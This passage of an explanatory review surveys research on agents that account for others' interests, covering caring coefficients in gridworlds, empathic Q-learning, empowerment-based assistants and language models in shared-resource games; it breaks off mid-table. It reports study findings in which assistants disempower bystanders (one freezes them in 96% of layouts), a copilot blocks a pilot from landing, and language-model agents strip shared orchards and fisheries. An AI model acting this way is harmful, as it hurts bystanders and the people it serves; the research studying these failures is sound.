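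−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂

This gives 90α₂ = 1, or α₂ = 1/90. One step by the acting agent saves the other agent 90, so a coefficient of about 0.011 is enough. The agent is indifferent between going first and going second when

−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂

This gives 8α₂ = 8, or α₂ = 1. Above that value, the acting agent waits and loses eight steps while the other agent gains eight, so the total stays at −58. Increasing care to 1/90 prevents a disaster, but increasing it beyond 1 only changes which agent waits.

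The low threshold depends on the penalty the researchers chose for failing to make a box. If that penalty is P, the other agent gets −23 − P when the key is gone, and the threshold becomes 1/(P − 10). With P = 20, it would be 1/10. So the result supports the claim that a little care is enough when the harm is large and easy to prevent, but the value 1/90 is specific to this map.

The other agent can't learn, so the test also can't show a problem that two considerate agents might have. If both had a coefficient above 1, each would prefer the other to take the key first.

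### Several later agents with different needs

The remaining gridworlds show how the choice of formula changes what the agent does. In one, six agents each have their own door and all want to play with the same doll. The acting agent, one of the six, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere and goes out through its own door. If only its own task counts, it takes the doll with it.

Under the expected-return version, the agent puts the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. Under the worst-case version, it minimizes the doll's distance from the agent who is furthest away. Under the version that gives no credit for improvement, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for the sixth agent. The stand-in agent leaves the doll at its own door.

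These placements don't seem to depend on the coefficient's exact value. The 2022 paper uses α₂ = 10, while the workshop version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describes the same placements with α₂ = 5. The coefficient is divided evenly among six value functions, so each agent's steps count 1.7 times as much as the acting agent's with α₂ = 10, and 0.8 times as much with α₂ = 5.

In another gridworld, the acting agent can give each of the other agents a different weight. Three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to one of them. The gardener loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives the third agent, a neighbor, the same weight as itself. If the gardener's weight is 0, the acting agent walks through the garden, and if it is 1, the agent goes around. If the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which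 also forces the neighbor to take the longer path.

The fence makes the group worse off overall. Suppose that the neighbor would otherwise have crossed the garden once, and that the detour takes d extra steps. The fence then causes a loss of 50 + d and spares the gardener a loss of 20. The agent builds it when 20 times the gardener's coefficient exceeds 50 + d. Since the agent preferred the detour at a coefficient of 1, d is at most 20, so the threshold lies between 2.5 and 3.5. With equal weights, a fence would be worth building only if more people were coming. If d were 4, there would have to be at least four. A high coefficient for one person can therefore harm a bystander who has a normal coefficient, and the designer couldn't detect this harm from the reward alone.

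The mail-room test uses skills instead of value functions. The acting agent uses a key to fetch a package and then has to store the key in one of three places. Five other agents may need the key afterwards, and the acting agent considers each equally likely to come next. The researchers only had to specify which agents could reach each place.

| α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Agents who can reach it |
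|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area | 100% |

The agent's choices can be used to estimate roughly how far apart the places are. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 adds 0.4α₂ to the bonus. The agent does this at α₂ = 5, so the extra walk is at most two steps. Moving the key to the Common Area instead of Room 2 adds another 0.2α₂. The agent does this at α₂ = 25, so the walk to the Common Area is at most five steps longer than the walk to Room 2. The coefficient had to be high because only one of the five agents is shut out of Room 2, and the formula gives that agent a weight of one fifth. If the bonus depended on the worst-off agent, Room 1 and Room 2 would both score zero, and a coefficient just above 7 would always be enough to get the key to the Common Area.

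### How much such small worlds can establish

The results show that ordinary Q-learning can optimize the considerate reward once somebody supplies the right numbers. This matters because a learning algorithm can fail to find a reward's optimum even when that optimum is sensible. Peanut is a single counterexample, but it is enough to show that an agent's own abilities can be a bad guide to what others need.

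These experiments are weak evidence about how often considerate agents would help in practice. The researchers designed each scenario to produce a particular difference, and no people took part. In Peanut, the next cook follows a fixed policy and can't disinfect the kitchen, ask for help or learn to bring a cloth.

The learning method doesn't extend easily to larger worlds, because the table of Q-values becomes too big. Training took 38 seconds in the kitchen test. The researchers could use a learning rate of 1, which completely replaces each old estimate, only because nothing was random. When they put two agents on the Craft-World map at once, they had to remove the extra wood and hammer to keep the number of states manageable. They acknowledge in the preprint that real agents seldom take turns so neatly, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

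### A larger test with simulated robots

No one seems to have independently replicated these gridworld experiments, but *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) tried a similar idea in much larger simulated homes and restaurants. Several robots share a building and receive tasks one at a time, and each starts from the state the previous one left.

Their robots plan instead of learning by trial and error. For each task, the planner generates several plans that leave objects in different places and conditions. It then adds each plan's cost to the expected cost of every robot's next task and picks the plan with the lowest total. All the costs have equal weight, which corresponds to a caring coefficient of 1 for each robot. A separate neural network for each robot estimates its expected cost, so adding a robot requires training only one more network.

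In the restaurant, only the cook robot can use the stove, only the cleaner can wash dishes, and only the server can serve meals. A robot that gets stuck can ask an idle one for help, which adds 100 seconds. When the cleaner has to clear a table and is alone, it puts the dirty bowl on the nearest counter. If the cook is there too, the cleaner washes the bowl and stores it near the stove. If all three robots are present, the cleaner leaves the clean bowl at the sink, where they can all get it.

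In the restaurant, the average task over 200 sequences of 30 tasks took 377 seconds when robots considered only the current task, 321 when they also considered their own next task, and 299 when they were courteous. Courtesy therefore saved 6.7% compared with robots that planned only for themselves. In homes, where two robots had the same abilities but different duties, it saved 4.5%. Most of the improvement in the restaurant came from the robots' planning for their own next task. This fits an earlier result in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024), where a single robot that anticipated its own later tasks reduced plan costs by 5% in homes and 31.5% in a restaurant.

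How much courtesy saves depends on how costly it is to be stuck. The researchers varied the cost of asking for help in shorter sequences of 15 tasks and measured the average seconds per task:

| Cost of help | Current task only | Own next task too | Everyone's next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 244 | 246 |
| 100 | 336 | 316 | 283 |
| 200 | 408 | 356 | 337 |
| 300 | 453 | 399 | 352 |

When getting help carries no penalty, considering later agents makes no real difference, because any robot can have a mess fixed at once. This qualifies the kitchen results, where the next cook's losses were infinite because the cook had no way to recover. Many real side effects are closer to those in the restaurant, where somebody can fix the problem with some loss.

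The task times exclude planning time. With help set at 100 seconds, courteous planning took 30 seconds per task, while planning for the current task alone took a tenth of a second. If the robot had to stand still while it planned, planning would use up more than half of the 53 seconds it saved. Selfish foresight took longer to compute, at 48 seconds, so courtesy still did better than selfish foresight with planning time included.

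Talukder and colleagues also gave the cleaner no tasks of its own and let it spend up to 100 seconds tidying after every two tasks by the cook and the server. The average time per task fell from 507 seconds to 263. Adding the cleaner's maximum time, 50 seconds per task, still leaves a large saving. But the comparison was with a restaurant that had no cleaner, so some of the gain comes from having an extra robot to wash up.

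The restaurant averages combine all the robots, so they don't show which robots do extra work and which benefit. The cleaner, for example, may be doing extra work mainly for the cook and the server. The gridworld tables list the acting agent's loss separately from the next agent's gain. Each network in the restaurant experiment also trained on a complete list of one robot's possible tasks and their probabilities, which strangers sharing a kitchen wouldn't have for each other.

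## Gridworld experiments in which others' goals are unknown

A machine that shares a kitchen with strangers won't have their value functions or a list of their tasks. It can instead estimate how well it would do in another person's position, or how many options that person has left. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on agents present at the same time, so some of the help in these experiments ends when the helper leaves.

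### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave a robot two value functions. Each was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values instead of keeping them in a table. One learned the robot's own prospects in the usual way. After each step, the program also built an imaginary state x′ in which the robot and the other agent had swapped positions, and used the robot's own network to estimate its prospects there. The second network, which chose the robot's actions, learned to predict

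σ · ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ) + (1 − σ) · γ max Q(x′, a′)

The selfishness weight σ runs from 0 to 1. At σ = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at σ = 0 only the other agent's estimated prospects count.

In one test, the robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in working order. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right damaged the other. The cat was the only danger in the room, so a selfish robot did well by hurting it. Robots with a lower σ hurt fewer cats and took longer to learn, but they eventually survived without harming the cat. They received no penalty for hurting it and relied instead on what they had learned from being damaged themselves.

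In the other test, a robot and a human collected batteries from a supply of nine. For each of them, the first battery they took was worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4, while a split of five and four would be worth 7.4 in total. The division was most equal at σ = ½. At σ = ¼, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

Imagining itself in a different position can correct one mistake of an agent that considers only its own return. In the doll experiment, imagining entering by each of the other doors would have given the agent a reason to leave the doll somewhere more central than by its own door. But the agent still imagines having its own body and tastes, so a tall agent in a short cook's position expects to reach the top shelf. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself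 into a wall but a cat doesn't. They suggest a more cautious version that carries over only negative rewards. This is a safer assumption than shared tastes because physical damage is bad for most bodies.

### Random goals in place of the agent's own

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* drops the assumption that the other agent has the same task. The agent learns a set of Q-functions for random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation, and applies them both to itself and to the other agent. Apart from a scaling factor, its reward is

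R(s, a) − w₁ · average of max( Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, a), 0 ) + w₂ · average of ( Qᵢ(o, a) − Qᵢ(o, ∅) )

where R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and o is the state seen from the other agent's position. The term with w₁ penalises the agent for reducing its own ability to pursue random goals. The term with w₂, the empathy term, rewards it for increasing the other agent's ability and penalises it for reducing it.

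The researchers based their gridworlds on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and −0.01 for each step, and nothing for rescuing people or sparing vats. If it walks into a vat, it stays stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it can learn from experience that being in a vat prevents it from doing almost anything else.

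The table gives the percentage of vats left intact at the end of training and, where somebody was trapped, the percentage of people rescued.

| Map | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest path | 4 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Occupied vat on the shortest path | 1; 99 | 100; 0 | 0; 100 | 0; 100 |
| Occupied vat off the path | 100; 0 | 100; 0 | 0; 100 | 0; 100 |
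| C-shaped map, nobody trapped | 50 | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| C-shaped map, somebody trapped | 50; 0 | 73; 0 | 50; 100 | 50; 100 |
| Rescue with a detour | 97; 4 | 100; 0 | 56; 100 | 52; 100 |

With only the side-effect penalty, the agent left vats intact even when people were trapped inside. This is a serious objection to discouraging all change, because the most helpful act available, breaking the vat, was irreversible. The empathy term produced the rescues, and adding the penalty made little difference when somebody was trapped. The penalty mattered on the maps without people, though on the C-shaped one the agent with both terms still broke a third of the vats. The ordinary agent had a 99% rescue rate on the second map only because the quickest way to the goal went through the occupied vat.

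The researchers also tested Bussmann and colleagues' method. With it, the robot rescued people whose vats were close to the shortest path but did badly when a rescue needed a detour. The formula above may explain why. It measures the other agent's prospects only after the next step, and assumes that the robot will act selfishly from then on. Smashing an adjacent vat improves the trapped person's prospects immediately, but walking towards a distant one doesn't. The newer method makes empathy part of the reward, so learning can pass the credit for a rescue back to the steps that led to it.

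Random goals stop the agent's estimate from depending on its own task, but the estimate still depends on the agent's body. An agent that could climb out of vats would learn that falling into one hardly matters, and might leave people there. Similarly, in the kitchen test, an agent without allergies did no more than clean a contaminated kitchen. Each update of Qᵢ also keeps the larger of the old and new estimates, so an estimate can never fall. This is harmless in a deterministic gridworld, but where outcomes depend on chance, the agent would treat its best outcome as typical.

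A recent variant uses observation instead of the imagined swap. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to the steps it saw others take. In three games that require cooperation, the best of these agents achieved more together than self-interested learners did. In two of the games, they also matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In the main experiments, however, every agent received the same reward for the same event. Mohamed and colleagues point out that when reward functions differ, the model estimates what the observer would have received in the other's place. The model also handles delayed benefits poorly. An agent that has just cleaned a river looks badly off, although apples will soon grow for it, so the researchers added an estimate of future value.

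### Measuring what others can still do

Empowerment measures how much an agent's own actions determine its future states, with no reference to what it wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

A is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, S is the state at the end of it, and H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Subtracting H(S | A, s) removes variety that comes from chance or from other people. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so a cook who can bring about eight different states has 3 bits of empowerment, and a cook whose actions all lead to the same state has zero.

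Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used three simpler measures. The first counts the states that another agent may reach within n steps if it follows its usual policy. The second is the entropy of those states, which gives less weight to unlikely ones. The simplest, which they call immediate choice, is the entropy of the other agent's next action. A helper can estimate all three by watching the other agent, whereas calculating empowerment requires a simulator and a list of that agent's available actions.

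Du and colleagues added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In their gridworld, heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated human who wanted to reach a certain square. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square it was. The researchers compared it with an assistant that inferred the goal from the human's movements. With the human in the center of the grid and a block on each side, the results were:

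| Assistant | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal, but the true one isn't a candidate | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, any square possible | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence. An assistant that instead increased the human's empowerment avoided this problem but took nearly twice as many steps as one that inferred the goal correctly. So a short, accurate list of what people want is better than a general concern for their options, but an inaccurate one can be much worse.

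Du and colleagues also tested a copilot program with 20 people who were trying to land a simulated spacecraft. They used the spread of final positions over ten random simulated flights as a rough substitute for empowerment. The success rate was 17% with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a bonus for a larger spread. The bonus made the copilot steady the craft, which gave the pilot time to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the pilot from landing, because landing ends the flight and the pilot's options. An assistant that values options too highly can therefore stop people from finishing a task.

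Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure in a gridworld where an agent wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead but gave heavy weight to later steps blocked the entrance, because an agent in a corridor has few places to go. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way and also learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the other agent. Du and colleagues' method held the door open only when it looked two to five steps ahead and kept the corridor clear only when it looked one or two steps ahead, so two steps was the only setting that passed both tests.

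In a test without a map, Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper divided three kinds of resources between two consumers, who each wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, and 7–8% of the time when it acted to increase their choice. A helper that received the consumers' own rewards did equally well.

Later research made empowerment practical in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behavior instead of the maximum. When the grid had five to ten blocks instead of two, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method earned much more reward. The researchers also proved that, for γ close enough to 1, a person's average reward is at least proportional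 to the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person can eventually reach every state. The second assumption is false for a cook who arrives after the food has spoiled.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They trained a model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is evidence that the approach can work with real users outside a gridworld, although the model helped the programmers using it, not those who would later work on the same code.

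More options aren't always better, however. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of vacation, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose partner can unlock a direct path to its target. Once the path is open, the agent has one more move but becomes more certain which move to make, so its immediate choice would fall. A helper that maximised immediate choice would therefore have a reason to leave the path locked. Similarly, raw eggs can become an omelette or a cake, so a helper that cares only about options would never leave a hungry person a cooked omelette.

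### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this with an assistant, the user it works for and a bystander. Let J(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with discounting, when the assistant follows policy π. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

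D = J(π_ref) − J(π) > 0

where π_ref is a reference policy. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. They call an action a tradeoff if, compared with the reference policy, it increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of extra tradeoffs the assistant makes, and let ε be the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then D is positive if ηδ > ε. For example, six extra tradeoffs (after discounting) that each take away at least 0.2 bits outweigh other gains of up to 1 bit.

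The theorem is nearly trivial, because it assumes that the losses exceed the gains and concludes that there is a net loss. The proof doesn't use the user's gain, so it would also work for actions that helped nobody. The theorem makes clear what to measure, but only experiments can show how often assistants make such tradeoffs.

For these experiments, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, which generates 5×5 gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. The generator places boxes around the user at the start so that the assistant has something to help with. The researchers made 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. On every layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither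 received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Increases user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

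The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two assistants with bodies, but it made a large difference for the more capable ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove it. The other assistant had less reason to interfere, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The harm didn't increase steadily with capability. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, which may be why it could more often avoid getting in the bystander's way.

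These percentages count any loss as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help a bystander as to hurt one would therefore count as disempowering in about half of the layouts, so the 96% is much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than the figures near 50%. The percentages also depend on the reference policy. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. The loss would be zero if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

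Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. With it, bystanders earned more reward and users earned less. The remedy works like a caring coefficient of 1 and raises the same question of how much a user should give up for others. It also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

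### Which effects outlast the assistant

In these experiments the assistant was always present, and some of its effects would end when it left. Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square. In another, it arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in the gap. A later agent would find the boxes still there but could walk through the squares the assistant had occupied. The trapped bystander would remain trapped. Freezing wears off after three steps, so the 96% figure has very little relevance to later agents, and the 58% figure without freezing is more relevant.

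Help can also either last or end when the helper stops. A smashed vat stays open and a block stays where the assistant put it, so rescues and cleared paths carry over to whoever comes next. A robot that takes fewer batteries also leaves more for anyone who arrives later. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, however, the door shuts as soon as the helper steps off the switch, and a copilot's help ends when the pilot flies alone.

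Swapping places is harder with a later cook, who has no position in the kitchen when the acting agent leaves. The designer would have to choose one, such as the doorway. The agent would then estimate how well it could do itself if it started there, which is the familiar stand-in with a new starting point. The agent can't observe a later cook either, because that cook hasn't done anything yet. Earlier cooks could provide evidence, but only if later ones resemble them.

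Empowerment is easier to adapt. The designer can calculate the next agent's empowerment from the terminal state, assuming the acting agent is gone, and use it in the considerate reward in place of a value function. Suppose the next cook could make eight different dishes if the fridge is shut but only two if the food spoils. Leaving the fridge open lowers the cook's empowerment by 2 bits, so the agent will take one step to shut it if α₂ is above ½. Even a useless kitchen would lower it by only 3 bits, so the infinite losses that cause trouble for value functions don't arise. Empowerment also stays the same if someone's rewards double. But it falls by the same amount whenever the options halve, whether the cook loses half the recipes for soup or every dish that is safe to eat with an allergy.

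It also matters which differences between states the estimate counts. Yang and colleagues' estimate records only where on the grid a person ends up. By that measure, leaving a fridge open does no harm, because a cook can still walk anywhere in the kitchen after the food spoils. Du and colleagues' gridworld estimate also counts the positions of the blocks. To protect later cooks, a designer has to include the food, which requires knowing something about what cooks do.

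*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that covers many people over time. The robot considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, without trying to infer which ones they hold. The measure raises the person's probability of achieving each goal to a power above 1, such as 2, and adds the results to get that person's score X. With a power of 2, two goals that are certain to be achieved give X = 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each give X = 1, so the robot has a reason to make outcomes reliable.

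In one version, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X over everyone low. It prefers giving two people four certain options each (a sum of ½) to giving one person 32 and the other only one (about 1.03). The unequal arrangement has more total bits, 5 instead of 4, but leaves one person with no choice. The robot's objective adds up these scores over all future times, with discounting, and also discourages it from trading one period's power for another's. The sum continues past the end of a task, so the next cook can count even if the robot never meets them, but only if the robot's model of the world predicts that the cook will come and what the cook will be able to do.

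## Experiments on shared resources that earlier users can exhaust

Fish in a lake or energy in a shared battery will recover if the current users leave enough behind. A user might do so out of foresight, because they expect to need the resource again, or out of care, because they want other people to have some. If the same user comes back later, both reasons lead to the same behavior, so an experiment can distinguish them only if somebody else faces the later shortage.

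### A pool that passes to strangers

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed such an experiment for human players, the intergenerational goods game. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another one follows.

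People who leave something in the pool get nothing back for it, so a selfish player with perfect foresight takes 20. Even so, 68% of players took a fair share of 10 or less. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool at that point, two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth. A greedy minority was enough to empty the pools, because if each player has a 68% chance of taking a fair share, all five do so only 15% of the time.

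Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote on how much to take, and gave every member the median amount. All 20 pools in this condition survived through every generation. Under this rule, three fair-minded voters out of five are enough to save a pool, so it would survive 81% of the time even if people's choices stayed the same. But people also became more generous, with 88% voting for a fair share or less, which raises the figure to 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people will make a sacrifice only if others can't make it pointless. In simulations that resampled the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when all five players had to follow the vote, but only 1.5% did when two of the five could take what they liked.

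These players didn't need to care very much about their successors. Suppose one person's choice decides whether the pool survives, and all later generations take their fair share. To preserve the pool, that person gives up 10 units, and an average of four later generations get 50 units each. This is worthwhile if the person's caring coefficient is above 1/20.

The voting experiments also suggest that people don't apply a fixed coefficient. Lowering the chance of another generation from 80% to 60% raises the necessary coefficient to about 0.13, because fewer people benefit. Lowering the amount a generation can take from 50 units to 30 raises it to about 0.12, because each person gives up more and later generations get less. If the coefficient were fixed, the two changes should have had similar effects on the pool's survival. Hauser and colleagues estimate, however, that the lower chance of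 successors reduced survival by about 9 percentage points, while the stricter limit reduced it by about 29. People seem to have responded more to their own loss than to the number of people they would help.

Other experiments with people compare the two motives more directly. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Sherstyuk and colleagues in which players found it harder to avoid harming the future when new people replaced them than when the same people stayed on. In another, by Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three did more for later groups when one member was assigned to speak for future generations.

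### When the same agents come back

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied resources that the same agents keep using, such as the apple patches in Commons Harvest and the river in Clean Up, which some of them must clean. An agent that strips a patch or neglects the river hurts the others, but it also reduces its own later harvest.

Self-interested learners often do badly in these games. One remedy is to make each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) traces this approach to several papers from 2018 and 2019. In one of them, Hughes and colleagues gave agents an aversion to unequal rewards, which improved cooperation. Such rewards work like caring coefficients for agents that are present at the same time.

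But preserving the apples doesn't always require caring about other agents. In Willis, Du and colleagues' self-interest experiments, a lone agent, with no others to care about, outdid seven cooperating agents. A lone agent gets all the apples that grow back because it waited. In a group, others take many of those apples, so foresight alone gives each agent less reason to wait.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models on new versions of both games. The map and some rules change between episodes, so the agents have to discover, for example, which apples are worth most. Five copies of a model play five trials of up to 400 steps. They can't talk to each other, but they can keep notes from one trial to the next.

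No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. From the third trial on, however, almost all of them concluded that waiting didn't pay, since the others would strip the patches anyway. When a single Claude agent shared an orchard with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others". An agent that cared about the others would not have counted those apples as a loss, so its earlier restraint was probably foresight. (People do better in a similar game. According to *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups usually finished with apples left, while groups of language models tended to eat them all.)

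The river results are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the quantity 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one does 60% of the cleaning and the others do 10% each. This number fell over the trials for all but one of the models, as agents saw others cleaning and decided to rely on them. In the mixed group, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after it noticed that another agent never did. It earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. Generosity could explain why it kept cleaning, but the Claude agent also needed a clean river to get any apples for itself.

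Each model played only three episodes as a team, so small differences between models mean little. The orchard and the river also reset before every trial, so no agent had to start with what an earlier one had left.

### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource. Its fishery has nearly the same numbers as the intergenerational goods game. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the lake recovers fully if the agents together catch no more than 50 tons.

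In the fishery, unlike in the intergenerational goods game, the same agents come back each month. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, each ends up with 120 tons after 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. In the intergenerational goods game, players who take 20 instead of 10 get twice as much. A selfish group therefore has a strong reason to preserve the lake but no reason to preserve the pool, although one agent in the fishery can still gain by taking more while the others hold back.

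Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and added newer models. They also tested a "universalisation" prompt, which asks agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. It tells them that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The table shows how many months the fishery lasted, out of 12, and each agent's average total catch in tons.

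| Model | Months | Months with prompt | Catch | Catch with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 26 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
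| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 25 | 26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

Only three of the 12 models kept the fishery alive without the prompt, and seven did with it. These models are old now, but the pattern helps to separate foresight from care. The prompt may have helped by raising a moral question, "What if everybody did this?", or by giving the agents information about the safe limit, which they could also use for selfish reasons. GPT-4o is the best evidence that the information mattered. It had been catching much less than the lake could sustain, and it caught 63% more with the prompt. An appeal to consider others wouldn't obviously increase its catch, while information about the safe limit helps agents that take too little as well as those that take too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) likewise attributes most failures in GovSim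 to agents' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they take.

The wording of the task also affects the results. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where trash piles up and somebody has to remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, but eight of the 11 models tested now lasted all 12 months in every run. Llama-3-8B's results probably reflect the change in wording rather than the model caring about housemates but not about other fishers.

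Bharadwaj and colleagues built universalisation into the learning algorithm. A Kant-Q agent keeps Q-values only for cases in which every agent takes the same action, and updates them only after steps when that happened. It therefore learns which action would be best for itself if all the others took the same one. In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 such agents learned to sustain the fish stock and share the catch equally.

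The same reasoning would lead agents to empty the pool in the intergenerational goods game. Each of a generation's five members gets 10 if they all take 10 and 20 if they all take 20, so their best common action is to take everything. Bharadwaj and colleagues' guarantees apply to symmetric games, in which all players get the same expected reward when they act alike. A generation and its successors aren't playing a symmetric game, because the successors' actions don't affect those who came before. Universalisation can therefore protect agents from each other without protecting anyone who comes later.

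### An energy reserve that the same agents drain

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked how much weight a selfish agent would have to put on the future to preserve a shared resource. Four copies of a language model act as households that draw on a common energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each has instructions to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasts. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know when the run will end.

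If the reserve holds S units and has capacity K, it gains rS(1 − S/K) units per round. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The households together need 11 kWh per round from the reserve, and the researchers varied r so that this maximum ranged from 13.75 kWh down to 9.17 kWh. When the gain is too small to meet the households' need, they can still preserve the reserve by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

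The researchers also calculated what selfish agents would do in the same situation with different discount factors γ. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, where 0 means the reserve never fell below that level and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Need ÷ greatest gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, γ = 0.90 | Selfish, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
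| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
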